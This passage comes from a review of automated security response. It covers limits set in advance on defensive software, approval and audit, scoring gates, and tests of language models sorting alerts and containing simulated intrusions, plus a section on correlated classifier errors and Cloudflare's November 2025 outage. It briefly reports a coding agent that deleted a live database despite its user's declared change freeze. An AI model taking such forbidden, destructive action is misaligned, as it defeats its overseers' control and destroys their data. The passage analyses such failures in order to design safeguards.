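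The method's most serious limitation is that it doesn't cover many urgent cases. If a computer in the organisation has already contacted a suspicious address, the address may belong to a legitimate service, or the computer may be infected and under an attacker's control. An infected computer needs a fast response, but after any such contact the software makes further checks or waits for an analyst. It does the same for stolen accounts and compromised servers, because somebody is normally using them. CISA has since moved Frick's paper on responding to indicators to an archive of material that may not reflect its current policy, though the paper's reasoning doesn't depend on any particular product.

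### Limits set in advance

An organisation can decide beforehand what its security software may do when an action could disrupt someone's work. In *REGARD*, Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023) took this idea from the rules of engagement that armed forces use. The organisation sorts the software's possible actions into those it may take alone, those that need a person's confirmation and those it must never take. A separate program checks each planned action before the software carries it out. Each rule specifies where the action comes from, what it would do (such as delete something), what it would affect, and whether to allow it. If a rule forbids the action, the program replaces it with a standard refusal.

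A system should enforce its limits outside the component that chooses the action. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. A snapshot saved the data. The vendor then separated development data from live data and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act, so that safety no longer depended on the agent following instructions.

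Ghanem calls limits set in advance an "action envelope". A named, accountable person decides which actions the software may take at speed and within what bounds. Five criteria guide the decision:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consequence | How severe the harm is if the action is wrong |
| Reversibility | Whether people can undo the action, and how quickly |
| Time-criticality | How the decision window compares with the time a competent person needs for a review |
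| Verifiability | Whether something independent of the model can check its work |
| Adversarial exposure | Whether an attacker can shape the information behind the action |

Ghanem ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". An action may run without approval, inside the limits, if human review would take longer than the time available to decide and the action is either easy to undo or independently checkable. A person must be able to veto the action while it runs, and someone must later audit a sample of the actions.

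The software may block a source of traffic without approval if the block expires by itself. It may isolate a production machine without approval only if the organisation has tested a way to restore the machine automatically. Otherwise, a person has to approve each case. If an action falls outside these limits and can't wait for approval, the software may not take it, and the organisation accepts whatever damage the attack does in the meantime.

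People always make some decisions, including whether to change the limits or replace a model. Under this rule, a company would have to approve each new SnortML model before its firewalls used it, even though Cisco delivers the models in routine updates.

Ghanem's rules can conflict, and Ghanem doesn't say which takes precedence. Suppose an anomaly detector blocks an address for an hour. The block is urgent and easy to undo, so it qualifies for automatic action. But under another rule, the software may only advise if nothing independent can check its result and the attacker controls the traffic it analyzes. Much of intrusion detection fits this description, so the choice of rule would determine whether the software may act on its own in a large share of cases.

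Ghanem's definition and detailed criteria also conflict over actions that are hard to reverse. The definition counts an action as within the limits only if people can reverse it in a tolerable time, but the criteria also admit an urgent action that is hard to reverse if an independent check supports it. Under the criteria, software could wipe a server after an exact match with known ransomware, which the definition would forbid. The definition is safer because an independent check cannot restore the wiped data.

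### Approval at high volume

Ghanem argues that having a person approve every action becomes a formality when there are too many cases, though some managers prefer this to trusting any set of limits. People who watch a usually reliable machine stop checking it properly, and the research Ghanem cites found this in experts as well as novices. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, checking a sample of actions afterwards will catch more errors than approving each one beforehand.

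Ghanem presents this as an untested hypothesis, and a simple calculation suggests that it holds only in some circumstances. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, ten of them wrong. An analyst who reviews every action before it runs has about 29 seconds for each. An analyst who audits a random 50 has almost ten minutes for each, but will find only 5% of the errors on average, even if the audit never misses one in the sample. Approval would find fewer errors only if the analyst caught less than 5% of them, and it stops the errors it catches before they do harm.

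Audits do better when the same fault causes many errors. If one bad detection rule produces all ten wrongful actions each day, the audit has about a 40% chance of finding one of them on the first day, and about 92% within five days. Correcting the rule then prevents all the later errors. An analyst who rejects three of the ten every day, without asking why they keep appearing, lets the other seven go ahead. Auditing also avoids the delay that approving each case adds to the response to real attacks.

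To test whether reviewers are checking a machine's decisions, Ghanem recommends inserting known errors and counting how many they catch, and recording each reviewer's judgement before showing them the machine's. If a machine is sometimes wrong and its reviewer never overrules it, the review isn't working. The ability to veto an action needs a similar test. In *SecODD*, Kang and colleagues propose estimating the probability that a qualified person can override an action in time, using records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts and whether anyone is on call. If a company has nobody on duty at night, that probability may be close to zero until morning.

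### A numerical gate

Software can also compute a score for each action and proceed only if the score is high enough. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* describes GuardedAct, which repairs online services by this method. A language model proposes several repairs, and GuardedAct tries each one on a simplified copy of the service. It then scores the repair with the confidence formula given earlier:

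confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max)(1 − *r*)

Here *B* is the repair's scope, *B*max is the largest scope proposed, and *r* is how easy the repair is to undo. GuardedAct estimates *B* by measuring how much of a simulated minute each component within three steps of the one under repair spends badly slowed or returning errors. Busy components count for more. If the score is at least 0.6, the repair runs without human approval.

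Limiting the rate of requests has an *r* of 0.45. If it has the largest scope of the proposed repairs, its score is 1 − 1 × 0.55, or 0.45, and a person reviews it. At half that scope, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.725, and the software proceeds. The same calculation for all five kinds of repair gives these results:

| Repair | *r* | Score at full scope | Score at half scope | Automatic up to |
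|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Any scope |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.725 | 73% of the largest scope |
| Send traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 57% |
| Stop giving a component new work | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 44% |

Returning to an earlier configuration never needs approval, however many users it affects. The decisions depend heavily on *r*, which is based on 30 labelled recoveries, an average of only six for each kind of repair. If the true value of *r* for rate limiting were 0.60 instead of 0.45, the software could limit requests at full scope without approval.

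Another problem is that *B*max depends on what else the language model proposes. If rate limiting is the only proposal, its scope is the largest, so it scores 0.45 and goes to a person. If the model also proposes a restart with twice the scope, rate limiting scores 0.725 and goes ahead, even though it affects the same users and is no easier to undo. Dividing by a fixed maximum, such as the scope of an outage of the whole service, would avoid this.

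The researchers tested GuardedAct by causing five kinds of fault in a demonstration social network, 100 times each. When a language model acted directly, it restored the service within five minutes in 64% of trials and harmed 25.6% of the previously healthy components. With GuardedAct, these figures were 87.4% and 5.2%, and 35% of the actions went to a person. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut harm from 12% to below 2%, but recoveries fell from 94% to 65% because people had to review many more actions.

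Every trial began with a real fault, so the results don't show what GuardedAct would do about a false alarm, which is the main worry in network defence. The formula has no term for the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that the software could still repair the wrong component if the repair looks safe. A security team could borrow the estimate of scope, which most of the other rules lack, but would have to add a test of whether the diagnosis is correct.

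### Acting only when an undo is ready

*SENTINEL-RL*, an Indiana University design for an automated security team, lets software take only reversible actions without approval. The software must write an undo script for each action it proposes and attach it to the incident ticket. An analyst can then run the script with one click, much as a Microsoft customer can release a contained device.

A language model called the critic checks that the evidence supports a reversible action before the action runs. The designers also describe a simulation of the network that would catch actions with wide side effects, such as quarantining the only server that looks up internet addresses. Reading logs needs no such checks. A person must approve disconnecting a machine or shutting down part of the network.

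An undo script can become outdated if somebody changes the account's permissions before it runs, and it can't remove the residue. Requiring one is still worthwhile, because the software must then work out how to reverse an action before taking it, so the analyst doesn't have to do so during an emergency.

The experiments tested attack detection, not this rule. The trained model could gather information in four ways or end the investigation with a verdict, and none of these actions changes the network. The timed trials stopped when a recommendation appeared on the analyst's screen. The design is also inconsistent about approval. One part lets reversible containment run automatically, while another requires a person to approve every change to the infrastructure.

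STRATUS, a system that repairs online services, follows a stricter version of the rule. According to *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems for running such services, STRATUS guarantees that its repairs won't leave a service worse off. The guarantee holds only if nothing else is changing the service at the time, the undo restores the earlier state faithfully, and the risk of each step is bounded. In a network under attack, the intruder is usually making changes, so a defender can't count on the same guarantee.

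Evidence from live operation is scarce for all such systems. The survey examined 22 that use language models and found that 14 only gave advice, six could investigate without changing anything, and two, including STRATUS, could make changes by themselves. Neither of those two had results from a controlled comparison in live use. According to the survey, this is because testing a system with more authority exposes a working service to the errors under study. The one exception in the wider literature was Narya, which predicts failures and takes preventive steps. Its developers could compare outcomes over fifteen months of live operation because they allowed it only a narrow set of actions.

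### Declared operating conditions

Makers of self-driving cars specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as on motorways in good weather. Kang and colleagues apply the same idea to network defence. Before a defender may act alone, the company declares which assets it may act on, at what times, around what data and with which responses. Kang and colleagues give this example:

| Condition | Allowed | Not allowed |
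|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production computers, test accounts | Production access roles, services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migrations, software releases |
| Data | Public and internal data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Watch, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

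An action can run without approval only if it satisfies all four conditions. The defender may therefore isolate a test computer on an ordinary supervised afternoon, but not during a software release.

In the earlier example, where a defender mistook a bulk migration for ransomware, the company had left the migration out of its declared conditions. Kang and colleagues recommend that a defender only advise when it lacks current information about planned changes. Somebody who knew about the migration could then dismiss the alarm. But if the list of planned changes failed to update on the night of a real ransomware attack, the defender would leave the server connected until somebody responded.

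In their other example, a defender has permission to revoke every account's credentials. After maintenance, the login system's clocks drift. Many one-time login codes depend on the time, so employees' codes start to fail in large numbers. The defender mistakes this for an attack with stolen passwords and locks everyone out. Kang and colleagues would take away its authority to revoke credentials across the organisation and require two people to approve that. If the clocks were out of step, the defender could still slow down logins or ask for more proof of identity.

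The example conditions could leave a company unprotected at night. They allow automatic containment during supervised operation, but most ransomware attacks in Sophos' cases began outside business hours. To use automatic containment then, a company with no night staff would have to approve nights as periods with few changes and accept that nobody would be there to veto an action.

Kang and colleagues also allow exceptions. A defender may temporarily gain permission to isolate a production machine when there is a severe sign of ransomware and recent confirmation that the company can trust the systems involved. But bulk file renaming can look like such a sign, so the exception could let the migration error happen again. Kang and colleagues recommend requiring a second, independent sign after such an error. This would help more, because a migration renames files but doesn't leave ransom notes.

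Someone also has to keep the conditions up to date. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* recommends that security staff choose which responses to automate, that developers work out the effects on the organisation's own software, and that lawyers or compliance staff assess the legal risks. It describes automated response as usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team, although these organisations often have nobody available to review an alert at night.

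### The same action under different rules

The rules conflict on some of the most common containment actions. GuardedAct is not in this table because it covers repairs rather than containment. Some entries extend a rule to a case its designers don't discuss.

| Action | Low-regret method | Ghanem | SENTINEL-RL | Kang and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Analyst decides | Automatic, if the company has tested automatic restoration | Person approves | Automatic, within the declared conditions |
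| Isolate a server that customers use | Analyst decides | Automatic, if the company has tested automatic restoration | Person approves | Two people approve, unless an exception applies |
| Revoke credentials across the organisation | Analyst decides | Person approves | Person approves | Never automatic |

The rules disagree about the laptop mostly because they classify actions differently. SENTINEL-RL treats every disconnection of a machine as irreversible, which is reasonable for a hospital server but hard to justify for a laptop that one command can reconnect. Ghanem's rule depends on a tested restoration, but an administrator may be able to reconnect a busy server as quickly as a laptop, even though interrupting the server does far more harm. Kang and colleagues avoid both problems by considering the response together with the machine it affects. Their approach takes more work because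 the company needs an accurate list of its machines and their uses. If a server is listed incorrectly, it could be disconnected without anyone's approval.

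## How well learned defenders judge when to act

A model must still judge every case that falls within limits set in advance. Researchers have tested this judgement in simulated networks, where they know which events are attacks and can count the attacks a model misses and the legitimate users it cuts off.

### Faster containment of fewer attacks

Jérémy Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, published in November 2026, simulates a technology company with 200 employees, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The test period included 73 attacks and legitimate activity that resembled them, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage. Detection software combined weak signs of attack into 114 alerts, which covered 39 of the attacks. The other 34 raised no alert, so no method of reviewing alerts could have contained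 them.

A language model labelled each alert as malicious, benign or in need of review, and gave a confidence score. Canale compared two ways of responding. In one, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, the system immediately isolated the machine or account if the alert was labelled malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed alerts labelled benign, and left the rest for a person to review.

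| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The model cut the analysts' reviews by more than 90% but contained 15 fewer attacks. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the 20-minute gap between them is not the time saved on a typical case. The figures for human review may also be too favourable, because Canale gives the simulated reviewers a delay but does not mention them making mistakes.

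On average, two of the model's 16 isolations a day were wrongful. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this to 1.3 out of 14. But the test covered only a day and a half, so the apparent improvement is a difference of one wrongful isolation, from three in total to two.

### Attacks closed as harmless

Automatic containment stopped fewer attacks largely because the model also closed alerts about real attacks. Closing an alert is also an automatic action. Reopening it takes seconds, but someone has to notice the error first, and an intruder has no reason to report it as a locked-out employee would. Defenders may first learn of the error when stolen data is offered for sale.

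Canale measured these closures by sending every alert to two Google models. Each model received up to 25 of the events behind the alert, along with context such as the employee's role and usual working hours. An attack counts as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

| What handles the alerts | False alarms left per day | Detected attacks lost, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
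| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 2.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, able to look up further events | 9.3 | 9 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also wrongly closed real attacks. Gemini 4 closed 12, almost a third of the attacks, and the other model closed 17. These numbers are close to the 15-attack difference in the containment test, which suggests that wrong closures account for most of that difference. Letting Gemini 4 investigate further reduced its wrong closures by three but left nearly three times as many false alarms.

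The models cited only events they had received, and when an alert concerned an attack, most of the cited events belonged to it. The errors seem to come from how the models interpreted the events.

The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. A common measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The small model scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Confidence this unreliable is a weak basis for letting a model act whenever it passes some threshold.

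An audit of closed alerts could catch such errors, but the simulation makes this look easier than it is because the simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day. The small model closed about 80 of the 114 alerts, and at least 31 of the closed alerts showed part of an attack, so an analyst who checked ten of them at random would almost certainly find an error. If only one closed alert in 1,000 came from a real attack, a check of ten would include it about 1% of the time.

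### Limiting what the model may close

Canale next set fixed limits on when the model can close an alert. The detection software gives each alert a risk score, and alerts that score 0.9 or more go to an analyst regardless of the model's output. The model can close any other alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. On the original alerts, these limits reduced the small model's losses from 17 attacks to 11 but raised false alarms from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

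The results were much better in a complete system with improved detection software, which also sent certain rare and severe signals straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, the software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those 127, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 judged the other 25 and missed none, while cutting false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The study's own comparisons show a larger effect from the improved detection software than from the limits, which Canale credits in the conclusion. Without any limits, Gemini 4 would have lost only four attacks across the three periods. The software links related accounts and machines, so one attack tends to raise several alerts, and the model has to close all of them to lose the attack. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks still had another alert open. The software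 also makes the queue longer. About 124 alerts a day reached the analysts even after the model had closed some.

In three further simulated periods, Gemini 4 did lose four attacks. The detection software found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had tuned it for, but only 17% of the others. Limits on closing alerts don't help with the attacks it misses, because those attacks never raise an alert.

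Canale tested the limits only on closures and did not repeat the containment test with the limits in place, so it is unclear how many of the 15 missing attacks a limited model would have contained.

### How a reward can favour the wrong error

A model trained to judge security alerts learns from the penalty its designers set for each error. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, first on correct answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and the training favours those that earn more points. A correct verdict earned 1 point, and closing the alert for a real attack lost 1 point. Sending a real attack to a person earned 0.5 points, and sending a false alarm to a person earned none.

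Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack. The average reward is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, for closing it and 0.5*p* for sending it to a person. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, so a model that maximised this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

The threshold is very different when costs are measured in money. If a review costs $50 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs $300,000, closing the alert is cheaper only when *p* is below 50/300,000, or one in 6,000.

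Canale tested the trained models on 83 alerts about types of attack left out of their training. After one round of learning from correct answers, the model closed 36% of these alerts. Adding reinforcement learning raised the share to between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. Adding a second round of learning from correct answers, in place of reinforcement learning, lowered it to 13%.

Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not confirm it. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold to about 15%, but it reduced wrong closures with one random starting point and slightly increased them with another. The training method may be partly responsible because it compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales their scores, which can cancel out a larger penalty.

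The trained models also output a confidence of 0.9 every time because every training example had that value, so a threshold of 0.9 never stopped them from closing anything.

### Acting against the right target and the wrong ones

In another experiment, models made the opposite mistake and acted too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models on responding to a simulated break-in. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches valuable data and tries to copy it out. The model has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains, reset accounts and submit a report. Each model faced 40 scenarios, which contained text planted to mislead it.

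| Model | Scenarios with any containment | Scenarios with wrongful containment | Wrongful share of scenarios with containment | Average step of first containment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also isolated or blocked something harmless. They took roughly three wrong actions for every seven correct ones. Depending on the model, they checked trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of containment actions.

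Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most restrained, with wrongful containment in 45% of its scenarios, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2. It took no containment action in 15 scenarios, although each had a real attack under way. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek 3.2 or Gemini 3 to contain something harmless. Its longer investigations seem to have made it act less often without improving its accuracy.

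The overall score hid these errors. A model earned 1 point for each correct containment action and for each fact about the attack that it reported correctly. It lost 0.5 for each wrongful action, up to a cap, and nothing for failing to contain the attack. At those prices, an action is worth trying if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right:

(1/3 × 1) − (2/3 × 0.5) = 0

Once a model reaches the penalty cap, further wrongful actions do not lower its score. DeepSeek 3.2 scored highest despite wrongful containment in 26 scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest although it had the fewest such scenarios.

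Barnes designed the score for training, left a penalty for inaction to a later stage, and warns against using the total score alone to decide whether a model is ready for use. After a first attempt at training on these rewards, a small model carried out wrongful containment in 70% of scenarios, a higher rate than three of the four larger models.

The models in these two studies may have erred in opposite directions partly because of their instructions. Canale told the model that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, while Barnes listed every containment tool and gave examples of its use. Every OpenSec scenario contained a real attack, so the results can't show how often the models would act when an alarm was entirely false, which is the usual situation in a real network. Barnes also didn't test human experts on the same scenarios.

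All four models date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Canale's tests of alert sorting included Gemini 4, a successor to Gemini 3, and it still missed 12 of 39 attacks before the improvements to the detection software. But choosing what to isolate is a different task, so this is weak evidence about whether newer models are more careful about containment.

### Putting a price on a shutdown

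The judgment of defenders that learn from network data rather than text also depends on how heavily their designers penalize disruption. Nyberg and colleagues set the penalties in their cyber range, the test network described earlier, using ratings from an outside party. Each type of machine is rated from 1 to 5 for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each turn the attacker controls a machine, the penalty is the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. For each turn the defender keeps a machine switched off, the penalty is its availability rating, or half that if the defender instead blocks the machine's traffic to other parts of the network.

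An employee's computer, for example, is rated 2 for confidentiality and 5 each for integrity and availability. The defender loses 7 points a turn while an attacker controls it and 5 while it is switched off. For that computer alone, switching it off in advance is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise have more than a 5/7 (about 71%) chance of taking it over. This differs from the break-even rule given earlier because the defender loses the 5 points even when the alarm is right. Blocking the computer's traffic takes away only 2.5 points, which lowers the threshold to about 36%. On the file server, the defender loses 4 points whether an attacker controls it or it is switched off, so switching it off can be worthwhile only if this protects other machines.

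A defender needs good evidence to meet such thresholds, but the alerts in this network were noisy. With simulated employees at work, each possible attack step had an average 3.3% chance of raising a false alert in every 30-second turn, or about eight false alerts per step over a two-hour test.

The researchers trained one agent on perfect alerts and another on alerts with a 1% error rate. The next table shows the two kinds of cost separately for the tests against an attacker who took a direct route to one target.

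| Defender | Cost of the attack | Cost of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 |
| Acts on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| Trained on alerts with errors | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 |

The agent trained on perfect alerts caused more disruption than a simple rule that acted on every alert. An agent trained on data with errors caused about two-thirds less disruption than the first agent. The human defenders let the attacker do more damage than any of the automated defenders that acted, but they caused only a fifth of the disruption of the better agent. Only three people took part in this part of the test, so the size of the gap matters more than their exact scores.

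Comparing defenders with one that does nothing also helps check the experiment itself. For several rounds the attack software was faulty, and the researchers credited their agents with stopping the attack. They discovered the fault only when they saw how well the inactive defender performed.

### Disruption budgets

A designer can also restrain a defender by limiting how many disruptive actions it can take. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) tested this in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulator in which five cooperating agents defend a company's network for 500 steps. In each run, the agents could make up to 20 firewall changes and 50 restorations, which reinstall a machine and take it offline in the meantime. At most 10 of the restorations could be on machines with no visible sign of attack.

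During training, the agents received a penalty for each such action, and the penalty rose whenever their average use exceeded a budget. Once a budget ran out, separate software blocked further actions of that kind. In the results below, a security score closer to zero is better.

| Defender | Restorations per run | Runs over the restoration budget | Security score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
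| Acts at random | 426 | 100% | −5,149 |
| Trained for security alone | 355 | 100% | −3,979 |
| Trained with budgets | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |

With the budgets, only 2 of 600 runs exceeded the limit on restorations, but the agents scored slightly worse on security than doing nothing. Silva presents the lower score as a trade-off for acceptable behaviour. However, a company that left the defender switched off would also stay within the limit and would be at least as well protected.

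A more complex version, which also estimated how an attack might spread, scored −8,144 and exceeded the restoration budget in 14% of runs. Another version, designed to predict when the agents would exceed their budgets, averaged 39 restorations, which was within budget, but made 105 firewall changes, about five times the number allowed.

A defender may still be able to act with restraint and be effective. In the competition for which researchers built the simulator, the best hand-written defender scored −113 and the best learned one −193. Silva doesn't treat these scores as directly comparable with the new ones, but says the hand-written defenders did well partly because they restored machines selectively. The budgeted agents may have needed better training or a larger budget. Silva tried only one set of budgets and describes them as test values that a real organisation would replace with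 its own.

The restoration budget is also a crude measure of disruption, because it counts a central server the same as a spare laptop.

### What simulated disruption leaves out

None of these experiments measured the harm caused by wrongful actions. Canale counted wrongful isolations but didn't estimate how much harm they did, and the other researchers used points or budgets that someone had chosen. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single number may not capture what users and operators need.

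How the harm from a shutdown varies with its length and timing is as uncertain as the amount of harm. In the cyber range, the penalty for switching a machine off for two hours is exactly twice the penalty for one hour, at any time of day. A defender trained on this penalty would learn to keep shutdowns short, but a real factory needs it to avoid shutdowns at certain moments altogether.

Real employees also react to disruption. In the first version of the cyber range, the simulated employees could switch machines on, and they kept undoing the defender's shutdowns until the researchers removed that ability. People in a real office might move their work to personal laptops or ask to exempt their computers from the system. That would reduce the work lost to a wrongful shutdown but make the next attack harder to stop. After a few bad mistakes, managers might turn off automatic containment, and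 the company would lose its protection against real attacks.

An organisation could collect better figures by recording how long each wrongful action lasted, what it stopped the affected person from doing and what that cost. It could start with ordinary laptops, where mistakes cost little. The records would be of little use for estimating the cost of mistakes on important servers, where the uncertainty is greatest, because few hospitals would let a system wrongly isolate their main server to collect that data.

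## Errors repeated across many machines and errors provoked by attackers

Copies of the same model often protect thousands of computers, so its mistakes can happen much faster than staff can undo them. People who defend automatic action because it can be undone usually have a single mistake in mind, such as disconnecting a laptop that an administrator can reconnect.

An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes happen all at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, and its security software wrongly isolates each of them on one day in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, about ten laptops lose their connection each day, and the number rarely exceeds 20. If a shared cause affects every laptop at the same time, all 10,000 lose their connection on one day in 1,000 and none do on the other days. The average is ten a day in both cases. Staff who can release 200 laptops a day would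 need about 25 minutes a day in the first case and 50 working days to clear the backlog in the second.

### Why a model's mistakes come together

Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* includes tests of classifiers that decide whether a new program is malware. One of them, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. On 184,103 Windows program files, it caught 99.92% of the malware at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless files.

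Canale then left out of the training data every harmless file built with one of Microsoft's toolchains. A toolchain is the set of programs that turns a programmer's code into a finished application, and it leaves recognisable patterns in the files it builds. The omitted files included parts of Python and PowerShell, which are common on Windows computers. MalConv gave 18% of the omitted files a score above 0.999. It had apparently learned to recognise familiar toolchains and to treat an unfamiliar one as a sign of malware.

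A stricter threshold would not have helped, because flagging no more than 1% of these harmless files would have required a threshold so high that MalConv caught no malware. At a looser threshold of 0.5, it flagged 0.09% of harmless files from familiar toolchains and 29.9% of those from the missing one. Requiring high confidence before acting, a common safeguard, fails when a model mislabels a whole class of files with high confidence.

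Another classifier in the same test used structural features, such as the contents of a file's header, and still caught 99.2% of the malware. A security product could require both classifiers to agree before it quarantines a file, which would probably prevent most of these errors. The second classifier has to use different evidence, though, because a newer version of MalConv that reads files in full did no better than the original.

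Canale found similar shortcuts on other operating systems. On Linux, 61% of the harmless programs but less than 1% of the malware used a format that lets a program run from any location in memory. A classifier can score well by checking for that format, but this stops working once somebody writes malware that uses it. On Macs, one classifier ranked malware above harmless files 99.9% of the time, but only 54% of the time after the format of the malware changed, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

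Suppose a software maker switches to a new toolchain and sends an update to all 10,000 laptops overnight. The classifier then quarantines the new file on every one. The security team couldn't have prevented this by testing its own updates, because neither the model nor its settings had changed.

A cap on automatic actions would limit the damage. If the system may quarantine the same file on at most 50 laptops an hour, and an analyst needs an hour to recognise the mistake, 50 people lose the application instead of 10,000. But ransomware can also appear on all 10,000 laptops at once, and the same cap would then leave 9,950 of them unprotected until the analyst acts. A team could set a higher cap for new files than for files that have been on its machines for months without trouble, because a sudden verdict against a familiar file is more likely to come from a change in the model than from malware.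 Separate caps wouldn't help with the new toolchain, because the updated file would also be unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues propose a slower cap, in which a defender that repeatedly makes mistakes about one class of critical machine loses its authority to act on that class. This prevents further wrongful isolations of payment servers after the first few, but it doesn't prevent a hundred that happen in the same minute.

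### When the error rate drifts

Errors can also multiply gradually. Canale trained a different classifier on three months of Windows files and tested it on files from the next eleven months, using a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files. In two of those months, it flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of them. A company that checks 100,000 harmless files a month would have expected 100 wrongful quarantines, but with the same threshold it would have had 620 in the worst month.

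The usual measure of accuracy gave almost no warning. In every month, a randomly chosen malicious file had at least a 99.8% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. That measure depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the number of wrongful actions depends on how many harmless files score above a fixed threshold. If all the scores rise together, wrongful actions increase but the order, and therefore the measure, stays the same.

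Canale recommends monitoring how often the threshold triggers an alert. A team can count alerts without knowing which of them are real, so it can notice a change within days. More alerts could also mean more attacks, so somebody has to check a sample of them before raising the threshold.

Retraining the model helps it keep up with new malware. Over the eleven months, malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. The classifier caught between 70% and 96% of this unfamiliar malware, compared with at least 97% of malware from familiar families. Monthly retraining kept the overall detection rate at 96% or higher. But vendors must then send a new model to every machine they protect, and a faulty update can do more damage than the drift it was meant to correct.

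### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

One of Cloudflare's services distinguishes human visitors to a website from bots, automated programs that may copy its content or try stolen passwords. A machine-learning model gives each request a score, and a low score indicates a bot. Customers write rules that act on the score, for example by blocking every request that scores below a certain value.

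The model uses a "feature file", which lists the traits it checks in each request. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network. Cloudflare (2025) explained after the outage that the file has to go out quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly. The company had therefore applied the usual argument for speed to its updates as well as its blocks.

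The trouble began with a routine change to database permissions, which let the query read a second set of tables describing the same data. The query then listed features more than once, and the file doubled in size. Cloudflare's software normally used about 60 features and had room for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit. The proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites, crashed when it tried to load the file, and visitors saw an error page.

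Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which kept running but could not calculate bot scores, so it gave every request a score of zero. Customers' rules treated the zero as a sign of a bot and blocked real visitors. Customers whose rules didn't use the score noticed no difference. Cloudflare hasn't published how many people these rules blocked.

The fault was in the model's input file, and the model had not misclassified anyone as a bot. When the older proxy couldn't produce a score, it reported the failure in the same form as a score. A separate value for "no score" would have let customers decide what to do with visitors the model hadn't assessed.

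| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Staff change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors reach customers' visitors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Staff route two important services around the failing proxy, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | Staff start work on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | Staff stop new files from spreading and successfully test an old one |
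| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last affected services recover |

Staff spent more than two hours working out what to restore. Once they had tested the old file, they put it in place worldwide in six minutes. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also happened to go down. Staff suspected a huge DDoS attack, and the company's expertise in such attacks may have made that explanation more tempting.

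Within minutes, ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, recorded errors at a large share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it watches. A smaller outage followed on 5 December, when another change applied worldwide almost instantly disrupted about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes (InfoQ, 2026).

### Releasing updates in stages

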